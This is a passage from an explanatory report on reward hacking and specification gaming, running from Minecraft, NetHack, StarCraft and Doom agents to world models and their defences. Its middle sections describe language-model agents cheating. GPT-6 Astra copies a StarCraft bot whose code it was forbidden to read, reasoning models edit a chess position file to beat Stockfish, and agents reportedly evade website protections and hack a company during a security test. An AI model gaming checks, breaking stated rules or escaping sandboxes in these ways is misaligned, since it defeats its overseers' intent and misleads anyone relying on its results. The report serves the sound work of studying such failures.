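The result also concerns the best policy, which an agent may not find in the available training time. In the VPT experiments, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone was to dig down as soon as the agent had a wooden pickaxe. But this left behind the crafting table the agent needed for its next tool. A badly chosen potential can delay learning in the same way.

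Removing the shaping rewards isn't necessarily safer, since StarCraft agents trained without them learned to hand control to the game's built-in AI.

### Minecraft items that nobody crafted

The main VPT agents didn't start from random play. OpenAI first trained a foundation model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video. It then used reinforcement learning to reward items that a player needs, or finds useful, for making a diamond pickaxe. The rewards included these:

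| Item | Number that earned a reward | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 |

The limits prevent an agent from making planks for ever. Everything up to and including the iron pickaxe adds up to 24 points.

According to Dharna and colleagues, a player can click on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and close the inventory before the game fills in the crafting grid. The item then appears in the inventory, although the player has used no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't count this as crafting, but the reward function wrongly counted the item as obtained, so agents learned to collect rewards for these phantom items.

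The limits may have made the problem worse. Only the first crafting table earned a point, so an agent that had already earned it with a phantom table would get no point for making a real one. The agent would earn points from the real table only later, when it used the table to make something else.

Agents that began with the general foundation model had this problem, but those that began with the early-game model did not. The early-game model was trained further on videos of the start of the game, in which people repeatedly make crafting tables and simple tools. The researchers think this made proper crafting familiar enough for the agent to keep following the real route. After reinforcement learning, the agent that began with the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Its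 reward reached about 25, compared with about 13 for the agent that began with the general model.

It is less clear how much of that difference came from phantom crafting. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers considered it the main reason the general model failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. The VPT paper describes an agent that got much further, to iron ore and furnaces, but failed to smelt the iron. The paper suggests that the foundation model smelted iron too rarely for the agent to learn how. Minecraft players need a working stone pickaxe to collect iron ore, so at least some of the agent's tools must have been real.

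A reward for the game's own crafting events, instead of for items that appear in the inventory, would have excluded the phantoms.

### NetHack agents that hallucinated the Oracle

One of the hardest tasks in the NetHack Learning Environment is finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the Oracle and no points along the way. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

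Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from NetHack and asked which one suggested better progress. They trained a small network to predict Llama 2's choices and used the network's output as a reward alongside the 50 points.

Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent completed the task in about 30 per cent of runs, while Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 per cent. But when Klissarov and colleagues examined the runs, they found the agent almost never left the first level.

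The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a kind of monster, which often meant surviving thousands of turns. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as random other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If it survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check relied on appearance, so it recorded that the agent had found the Oracle.

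The monster had to stay alive because each change of appearance was another chance for it to look like the Oracle. If the game chose evenly among 300 creatures every turn, for example, a monster would have about a 50% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 200 turns.

Agents trained only on the 50 points never discovered this. To earn their first reward, they would have had to survive for a long time, beat the right monster, eat it and then stop fighting. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce all of that in order. The language model's preferences rewarded several of these steps. They made agents better at fighting and staying alive, and two of the roughly 22 highest-ranked messages were offers to eat a corpse. The researchers had changed the environment so that agents could eat anything they carried, so comparisons with agents from earlier papers are not quite fair.

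Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because neither reward led to this behaviour on its own. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 but kept almost the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

They then fixed the check to ignore successes during a hallucination. The agent still found the Oracle in some runs, though less often. The second reward had therefore made the real task easier as well as the false one.

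### When a person judges success

Replacing the automatic check with a human judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents by showing people two short clips and asking which was closer to the goal. One task was to grasp an object with a robotic hand. The judges saw only one camera view, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

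In the Atari game Pong, the same method produced an agent that hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. The reward came from a network trained on the judges' choices, and the network gave these rallies high scores even though they weren't what the judges wanted.

### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Krakovna and colleagues expected better algorithms to find more loopholes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by giving agents of different sizes the same flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four environments, each different from a true reward that the agents never saw. For example, one proxy gave too little weight to part of the true reward, and another measured traffic on only part of the road. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending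 on the environment.

| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell in larger models | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One traffic task shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was supposed to keep journey times short, but its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little, while larger models stopped their cars on the slip road. If 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and letting another merge would leave all 21 travelling at 28, stopping the new car gives a higher average of 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, even though that car never arrives.

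The change from merging to stopping came abruptly as the models grew. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions and warn that the results from smaller models gave little sign of them. A test on a weak agent can therefore miss a flaw in the reward that a stronger agent would exploit. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated across runs, which might have led a designer to trust the proxy.

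Pan and colleagues tried to catch the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The results for Riverraid, the only video game in the study, were less worrying. In one version, the agent earned rewards for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score rose too. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while time kept passing, which earned a high reward for peaceful survival. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

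Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five failures in nine doesn't estimate how often this happens. It's also clearer in some cases than in others that the agent did something wrong. In the insulin task, the larger models lowered the patient's health risk but used more expensive treatment, and the true reward counted only the cost. Many people would prefer the larger models' choice. The traffic cases are better evidence, since the cars defeated the purpose of the system. The study used fairly small networks trained from scratch, so its thresholds don't carry over to current models, but it shows that more capacity can make a flawed reward more harmful.

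In later cases from games, more capable systems did not always exploit more. In the Oracle task, Klissarov and colleagues tried three sizes of Llama 2 as the source of the second reward. The agent completed the task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the 13-billion or 7-billion versions. Since the agent usually completed the task by hallucinating, the largest model probably led to more exploitation. In Minecraft, by contrast, only the more skilled agent avoided the phantom items.

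The difference may be whether an agent that can follow the intended route gains anything by doing so. A phantom crafting table earns one point and can't lead to later rewards, so an agent that knows how to make a real one has good reason to do so. A hallucinated Oracle earns the same 50 points as the real one without the dangerous journey down, so even an agent that could make the journey has no reason to.

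## The software around the game

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, some agents won battles by running out of the area they controlled, so that the game's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in the first experiments without shaping rewards, when agents were rewarded for winning but not for doing damage. The reward rose during training, and the team assumed the agents were learning to fight until it watched the battles.

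Winning by fighting requires the agents to learn precise movement and coordinate their attacks, while leaving the area only requires them to keep walking. Suppose an untrained team wins 1 per cent of the battles it fights and wanders out of the area in 5 per cent of episodes, and the built-in AI wins half the battles it takes over. In 1,000 episodes, the 50 handovers produce 25 wins and the other 950 battles produce nine or ten. Nearly three-quarters of the wins follow an exit from the area, so the learning algorithm makes leaving more likely.

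The reward was correct, since the team had won. The flaw was at the boundary between two programs. The designers had assumed that the agents would be in charge for the whole battle, but nothing in the code ensured this until they changed that boundary. Simply counting the agents' orders would have revealed the trick sooner than the reward curve did.

### What a code tool can reach

A game used as a test depends on several layers of software, and each layer relies on the others to behave as expected.

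| Layer | What it does | What a program with full access could change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Passes actions in, and observations and rewards out | The result it reports |
| Engine | Applies the game's rules to each move | The rules |
| Files | Store maps, settings and saved positions | The position, without making a move |
| Network messages | Tell a server what the player is doing | Where the player claims to be |
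| Operating system | Runs the programs and controls their permissions | Which program plays |

The StarCraft II agents could choose only from a fixed list of orders, such as moving and attacking, but they bypassed the wrapper by walking over a line on the map. To get further into the software from inside a game, an agent would need something like the method that Super Mario Bros. players took months to work out, which makes the game run button presses as code.

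A language model with a code tool can run code from the start. It writes a command, and the harness passes it to the operating system, which runs it with whatever permissions the test's designer has granted. The game engine doesn't check the command against the rules, because the command isn't a move.

The action set A has grown from a few buttons to every program the agent can write, and the transition function T now covers the whole computer and anything it can connect to. If a designer still thinks only about the game, their T\* leaves most of this out.

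A language model's training text also includes a lot about software, such as save files and network protocols, so the model can look for these on its first attempt. An agent trained from scratch has to come across a boundary by chance many times before it learns to use it.

### World of Warcraft without a picture

Designers often grant this kind of access on purpose. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* described a run in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played an online role-playing game without seeing any rendered frames.

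In World of Warcraft, a program on the player's computer, called the client, exchanges messages with a server that keeps track of the shared world. Astra played on a private server running AzerothCore, open-source server software for an old version of the game. Instead of the normal client, Astra used agent-wow, an open-source client for AI agents. This client has no ready-made code for movement, combat or interaction, so the agent has to write its own.

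The developer of agent-wow gave Astra one prompt. Astra started with a new Orc character, completed every quest in the starting zone and reached the next village in 40 minutes with no deaths, according to the developer.

Astra wrote a module that collected messages from the server and kept them in memory. Tom's Hardware counted 28 kinds of message. A Python script read them to work out what was happening around the character, and sent messages back to make the character act. Astra worked with the messages directly, although the developer had expected it to build something more convenient on top of them.

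For the quests, Astra read the server's data files, which list who gives each quest, who accepts it when the player has finished, and where creatures appear. It did the quests in the required order, sold junk, put on better equipment and trained its abilities before entering the zone's last cave. It also picked up both of the cave's quests first, so one trip was enough.

Astra wrote a helper program that used the server's navigation mesh to find routes. The program took a start and a destination and returned a list of points to walk through, or an error if it found no complete path.

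The developer called this pathfinding "optimal" and added that the agent could "exploit map bugs" in places where collision data may have been missing. Astra may have run into these bugs just by following the navigation mesh, without looking for them. The tools that build navigation meshes usually work from the map's collision data, so they treat a rock without a collider as open ground, and the shortest path can go through it. In the Electronic Arts experiment, by contrast, the navigation mesh kept the scripted character away from the gap in the wall.

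There may also have been nothing to stop the character. Many online games leave most collision checks to the client, and the server only roughly checks the positions the client reports. Since agent-wow has no movement code, some walls might have stopped the character only if Astra had written code to check for them. The developer's remark is too brief to show which happened, or whether Astra recognised the bugs as bugs.

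#### What the run measures

The run is good evidence that Astra can write working software for an unfamiliar client and plan a sequence of tasks with it, but it provides no evidence about whether Astra can interpret the game's graphics. It was also a single run in a beginner zone, reported by the client's developer. Tom's Hardware gives no human time for comparison and doesn't make clear whether the 40 minutes include the time Astra spent writing its programs.

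The setup allowed Astra to read the server's files, so doing so wasn't cheating. The developer compares it to a person spending hours researching quests on Wowhead, a website about the game. The comparison is a little generous because, as Tom's Hardware points out, the server runs on these files, while a fan site's data may not always match them. The project's instructions also listed AzerothCore's source code as a resource, though the developer doesn't say whether Astra used it in this run.

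Whether such access spoils a test depends on what the test is for. To test whether a model can explore an unknown world, a researcher has to withhold the quest files, as VideoGameBench withholds data from the emulator's memory. A researcher interested in programming might provide everything. Readers need to know which files and tools the agent had, just as they need to know which harness ARC Prize used for each of Astra's scores on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

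About a month earlier, Astra had played through all of Portal, a puzzle game, in about 24 hours, using screenshots and the player's position. That run is better evidence of general game-playing than the World of Warcraft run because it covered a complete game and required the model to interpret images. The developer of agent-wow next wants to see whether several agents can team up. That would test abilities that the quest files can't replace, since no file lists what the other players will do.

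### The copied StarCraft bot

The same model also used files that were off limits under a test's rules. StarSkirmish, a benchmark created by Kai McPheeters, tests whether language models can write programs that play StarCraft: Brood War. Each model writes a C++ bot that plays as the Protoss against other bots on one of three maps, as Kotzer (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*.

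Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports that the models can compile their code, play practice matches and study the match records to find mistakes. The benchmark scores Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, at 100 points. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied as the best models, but both scored below Stardust.

The incident took place on 2 October 2026. According to Playtech, it happened in Hillclimb, a longer version of the test in which the two models keep improving their bots and move up through five tiers of opponents. The top tier contains two bots written by people, Stardust and PurpleWave. Kotzer says each model had one hour, but Hillclimb has no time limit. Hillclimb fits the events better, since people watched Astra struggle over the course of a day.

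According to Bauer in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, the models could train against established bots but were expressly forbidden to read their source code. After repeatedly losing to bots written by people, Astra downloaded Stardust. Bauer writes that it built Stardust's code into its own work, while Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* reports that it ran Stardust in place of its own bot.

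McPheeters gave his account in posts on X. According to Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*, he identified the copied bot as Stardust. He restored Astra's code to an earlier version so that the test could continue. A few hours later, he reported that Astra's bot could beat top-tier bots.

It is less clear how people discovered the copying. Adnkronos reports that McPheeters drew attention to it. Other people were also watching the matches, including the esports journalist Rod Breslau, whose post Kotzer quotes. Neither Kotzer nor Adnkronos explains what first made anyone suspicious. A sudden jump in results would be a good reason to suspect copying, but a comparison of the files would be much stronger evidence.

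Breslau and McPheeters both described Astra as frustrated. Playtech rightly notes that there is no evidence of this. A model can switch to another method after a series of losses without feeling anything about them.

Clubic infers that Astra must have had network access to download the bot. If so, the software did not enforce the instruction against reading source code. But if Bauer describes that instruction correctly, this is a clearer case than most game exploits, because the designer had written down the intended rule.

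People had found the same shortcut long before Astra did. In 2018, slightly changed copies of Nielsen's previous bot, Locutus, flooded tournaments. Bauer quotes this as the reason Stardust's licence forbids people to enter modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without Nielsen's written permission.

Clubic points out that any win with Stardust in charge would have belonged to Nielsen. McPheeters fixed that problem by restoring the old code, but Stardust may still have helped Astra. If Astra had read Stardust's source code, the text might still have been in the record of its work, where the model could draw on it. Kotzer mentions only the rollback. Astra's later wins would be better evidence of its own ability if McPheeters had also cleared that record.

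An earlier contest, LLM Skirmish, had a similar problem. Language models write code to fight each other in a strategy game, and the developer found that OpenAI's GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance. The developer estimated that about a third of the project's code went into strengthening the sandbox, according to a post reproduced by HN Showcase. This is one person's rough estimate, but it gives some idea of the work needed to enforce a rule in software instead of only telling models to follow it.

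### Chess against an opponent too strong to beat

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, set up a test of this kind in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). The researchers told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player. The models typed commands to the operating system, and a script passed their moves to the game. The script kept the current position in an ordinary file that the models could edit.

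A model could therefore overwrite the file with a position where it was already winning. It could also replace the opponent, or run a second copy of Stockfish and play the moves it chose.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by bypassing normal play in a little over a third of its runs, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about a tenth, though far fewer runs ended in a win that way. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

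The test shows what models do when they have almost no chance of winning honestly, so its rates can't be applied to games they could win. The instructions also differed from those in StarSkirmish. Palisade told the models to win and didn't forbid them to edit the file, so a model could have treated the whole computer as part of the puzzle. That is a reasonable defence of some of the runs, though rewriting the board hardly counts as winning at chess.

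Palisade later added newer models, including OpenAI's o3, which also often tampered with the game without being given a hint. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), Lars Malmqvist ran a related test in which models played a game of noughts and crosses they couldn't win legally. Some changed the state of the game or interfered with the opponent, and did so much more often when the prompt asked for creative solutions. The models acted in a computer system simulated in text, so the results are weaker evidence about what a model would do to real files. They do suggest that small changes in wording can greatly affect how often models cheat.

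Neither of these is an independent repeat of the chess test. All the models are also old, so their rates may be a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Do these flaws matter outside simulators?

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to real-world systems, even though the real world has no simulator. They saw the underlying problem as the designer's wrong assumption, which they called a "failure of abstraction" and which the agent exploited, rather than the bug itself.

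One example is a system that directs traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. If they are wrong, a capable enough agent could find a hole and use it to score well.

The objection is still partly right, because some exploits, such as those that rely on rounding errors, work only in the simulator. Only the general lesson about assumptions carries over from those cases, and it doesn't help much in predicting what a particular system will do.

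An older experiment with real hardware supports the reply. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitors it normally needs to keep time. The score rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles a second, and a steady rhythm over a two-millisecond sample, long enough for about 50 cycles.

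One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without being a stable oscillator. It used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The waves happened to be steady enough during the short sample to score well. The test used physical hardware rather than a simulator, but Bird and Layzell had wrongly assumed that the signal would have to come from the circuit.

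The objection is even weaker for the software around a game. A chess test involves the same kinds of files, permissions and network connections that a model uses when it works on a company's code. A model that copies a forbidden program to win at StarCraft could use the same commands to copy one on a company's computers. It may behave differently there, since the instructions and the task would be different.

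The number of attempts also matters. The StarCraft II agents found the edge of their area through extensive trial and error, but a traffic system on real roads couldn't go through thousands of episodes of crashes to find a security hole. Krakovna and colleagues' example therefore seems less likely for an agent that learns by trial and error. But Astra found and downloaded Stardust without thousands of resets, so the need for many attempts offers much less protection when language models have code tools.

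Cases have already occurred outside games. Clubic reports that OpenAI agents got around the protections of a United Nations website between April and June 2026 and sent more than 16,000 requests. According to Adnkronos, when the agents couldn't get the data they wanted, they reached their goal by using Google's XSS Game, an online exercise that teaches people about a type of website security flaw. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to improve its score, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026).

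Krakovna and colleagues also discuss the assumption that an agent can't change the definition of its own task. They say this holds in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where a reward function is stored on a computer and people's preferences are in their heads. An agent that can reach either one might change the goal instead of meeting it, which they call reward tampering. The chess test shows that a sandbox isn't always enough to make the assumption true, because the file that recorded who was winning was inside the sandbox with the models.

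## Worlds generated by neural networks

Programmers wrote the rules of all the games described so far. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of earlier play to predict how a world will respond to an action. An agent can train inside the model without the original game. The model only approximates the game's rules, and in 2018 an agent learned to exploit the differences between the two.

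### Training a simulator on recorded play

The network learns from recordings of play, which contain the screen image and the player's action at each step. It receives the recent images and an action, and predicts the next image. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted image and the recorded one. If the recordings also include rewards and deaths, the network can learn to predict those too.

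To use the network as a game, a program gives it a recorded moment and the agent's first action. The network predicts the next observation. The program feeds this prediction back in as if it were real, along with the agent's next action, and repeats the process. The network also predicts rewards, so reinforcement learning works as it would in an ordinary environment.

In the notation of the wall example, the network is now T, the implemented rules. Its designer wants it to copy the original game, so that game's code can serve as T\*, the intended rules. Nobody has written down T\* for most games, but here researchers have it and can test a suspicious policy by running it in the original game.

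### The monsters that never fired

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way on a task from the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. Its reward is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps across 100 games.

They first recorded 10,000 games of random play, then built the system in three parts.

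| Part | Adjustable numbers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Image compressor | 4,446,915 | Reduces each frame to 64 numbers |
| Predictor | 1,678,785 | Predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies |
| Controller | 1,088 | Chooses the agent's move |

The predictor carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. The controller takes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and the hidden state. An evolution strategy, the kind of method that found the Q\*bert score bug, searched for weights that kept the agent alive longest inside the predictor. This training needed no images because the predictor works with the compressed numbers.

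The predictor learned much of the game from the recordings. It moved fireballs across the room and stopped the agent at the side walls, but it couldn't keep track of the number of monsters.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that exploited a flaw absent from the real game. In some rounds, it kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the agent moved so as to make it disappear.

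Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predictor's whole hidden state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. The Super Mario Bros. players spent months studying the game's memory to find inputs that would disturb it. The Doom controller could read the hidden state from the start, and the search could try thousands of ways to use it.

### Adding randomness

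The predictor gives probabilities for several possible outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding back, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing. At τ = 1, the chance stays at 10 per cent. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1.2 per cent, and at τ = 0.1 to about 3 in 10 billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16 per cent.

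Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The figures after the ± signs show how much scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
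| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the real game. It didn't need a trick, because the model's monsters failed to fire whatever it did. The danger was missing from the model, which is a different fault from letting the agent learn to disable it.

Raising the temperature helps with both. Monsters fire more often, and randomness repeatedly moves the predictor out of the states the agent is steering it towards. A trick that depends on an exact series of moves therefore fails more often, much as sticky actions disrupt a memorised run in an Atari game.

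At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the real one. At 1.30, the extra randomness made careful dodging less rewarding, because fireballs moved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Its score in the real game was only just above the pass mark but varied much less from game to game, which suggests a more cautious strategy. The instructions for the published code, in *world models experiments* (2018), use a temperature of 1.25 and give an expected average of over 900 steps in the real game, which fits between the results at 1.15 and 1.30.

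The scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to use the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Let J(π) be the score that policy π would really earn, and e(π) the model's error about it. Training inside the model then looks for the policy with the highest

J(π) + e(π).

A policy can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its score. Suppose 1,000 policies would all really score 100, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest predicted score will be about 165. Real errors aren't independent, but any search that keeps the policies with the highest predicted scores will favour overestimated ones.

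The model's errors tend to be largest in situations that are rare in the recordings. If the model overestimates how well the agent will do in one of these situations, the agent learns to keep returning to it. Underestimates do little harm because the agent stays away. Checking the model against other recordings of random play can easily miss the overestimates, since the same situations are rare in those recordings too.

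*World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as the Doom paper, describes a newer technique that probably makes the problem worse. Because the whole simulator is a neural network, an algorithm can calculate how a small change in an early action would affect the predicted reward many steps later. This makes learning more efficient, but the agent can end up exploiting an error in the simulator instead of improving at the task.

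*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order:

J(π) > J(π′) in the real world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model.

The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, a model will rate the worse policy above the better one for at least one pair, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same score. Outside those two cases, the model's mistakes cannot all be ties, where it rates two policies as equal although one is better.

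The proof doesn't show that training will find the reversed pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also shows, more hopefully, that under a looser definition of exploitation an agent can plan ahead within a "safe horizon" without exploitation.

### How this differs from a coding bug

If a wall lacks a collider, a programmer can add one, try to walk through the wall and be fairly confident that the rest of the level still works. A fault in the Doom predictor's fireballs is harder to isolate because no line of code controls them. The predictor's behaviour depends on nearly 1.7 million parameters, many of which probably affect the walls and monsters too.

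Researchers can record more play in the situation that went wrong and retrain the network, but this may change its predictions elsewhere, so removing one exploit may create another. Hand-written physics also has errors throughout a game, caused by its time step, but programmers know the formula behind them and can usually shrink them by making the step smaller.

A world model also cannot reliably reproduce a glitch that never occurred in the recordings it was trained on, so it is a poor tool for finding unknown glitches in the original game.

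### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

The Doom model imitated one room. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates a new world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory goes back as far as a minute. For example, trees beside a building look the same when they come back into view. The previous version was limited to 60 seconds and often went wrong much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

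The developer reported these figures but didn't explain in its announcement how it measured them. A limited memory could also create an exploit. If an agent could get rid of a pursuer by looking away until the pursuer dropped out of the model's memory, training would reward looking away.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used Genie 3 to train an agent built on Google's Gemini language model. The agent had learned from ordinary games, where it saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse. In cities generated by Genie 3, it practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on the scored attempts.

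The agent's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. But Genie 3 generated those landscapes too, so the improvement might partly reflect habits that work well in Genie 3 or get higher scores from the judge. The main results don't include a test of this agent in an ordinary game.

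There is some evidence that the judge's scores reflect real skill. The team used the same method in ASKA, a commercial Viking survival game whose rules are ordinary code. The trained agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour, progress that can be measured without Gemini's scores.

### From a learned Minecraft to the real one

Dreamer 4 is the better test of transfer. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, then trained the agent inside that model. The agent never practised in the real game.

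A person tested the world model by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and tried the same tasks in earlier models.

| World model | Length of memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |

In the large Oasis model, a few blocks placed by the player could grow into a large structure that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building could have exploited this. Dreamer 4 did not have this problem, but inventory items sometimes changed by themselves.

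Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in real Minecraft for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. The agent had been slower and less successful before it trained inside the model, when it only imitated the recordings, so what it learned in the model carried over to the real game.

Neither the SIMA 2 nor the Dreamer 4 results include an exploit like the one in Doom, and there seems to be no well-documented case in a modern world model. This is weak evidence that agents don't exploit these models. The most direct test is to compare each policy's score in the model with its score in the real environment, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. The main Dreamer 4 results give only success rates in the real environment, and SIMA 2's generated worlds have no original.

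### Defences

One defence is to train several networks on the same recordings. Where the recordings contain plenty of examples, the networks should agree, and where they contain few, the guesses should differ. The designer can then subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward:

r′ = r − λu,

where r is the average prediction, u measures how much the networks disagree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five networks all predict a reward of 10 for a familiar action, and predict 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action has the higher average, 12. But its predictions have a standard deviation of about 5.7, so with λ = 1 it is worth only 6.3, and the agent chooses the familiar action.

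The penalty fails if all the networks make the same wrong guess, which can happen because they share training data. It also discourages good strategies that nobody has recorded. Ha and Schmidhuber say uncertainty estimates in an earlier method, PILCO, reduced exploitation without fully solving it. Neither their experiment nor Dreamer 4 measures how much an ensemble would help. The planner that sent HalfCheetah into cartwheels used several prediction networks, but they did not protect against faults in the hand-written simulator.

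Another defence is to keep the imagined runs short, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and errors build up. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 90 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 right. Dreamer 4 starts its imagined runs from recorded moments and uses a learned estimate for rewards beyond the end of each short run, but that estimate can be wrong too.

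Hafner and colleagues also reduced the drift itself by having the network predict the finished image at each step instead of the correction needed to reach it. With this and a matching change to the training objective, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos fell from 124 to 57. The test used 20-second videos, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs.

Dreamer 4 includes other precautions. It penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. Its learning rule depends only on whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an absurdly high predicted reward affects learning no more than a modest one. The world model was trained on a uniform sample of the recordings, without the extra successful sequences that the agent imitated, "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model trained mostly on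 successes may predict success too readily.

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on new data from the real game. If an agent has learned to stand where the model wrongly predicts safety, it will do the same in the real game and get hit. A recording of that play gives the model the example it lacked. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended repeating this cycle for harder tasks, though they needed only one round for Doom.

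Some newer robot systems update their world models with new experience. DayDreamer does this while the robot is still collecting that experience, according to *Physical AI* (2026). The survey also warns that learned rewards need independent checks, since new images alone won't correct a faulty reward model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which adds new runs from the improved policy to the world model's training data, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy reaches.

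Results from Minecraft give a rough idea of how much practice in the real game helps. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained with the earlier DreamerV3 found a diamond at some point within 100 million steps of play in the real game, without any human recordings. Dreamer 4, trained only on recordings, found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its test episodes. The gap can't be attributed only to practice in the real game, because the first figure counts agents and the second counts episodes, and DreamerV3 had simpler controls for crafting.

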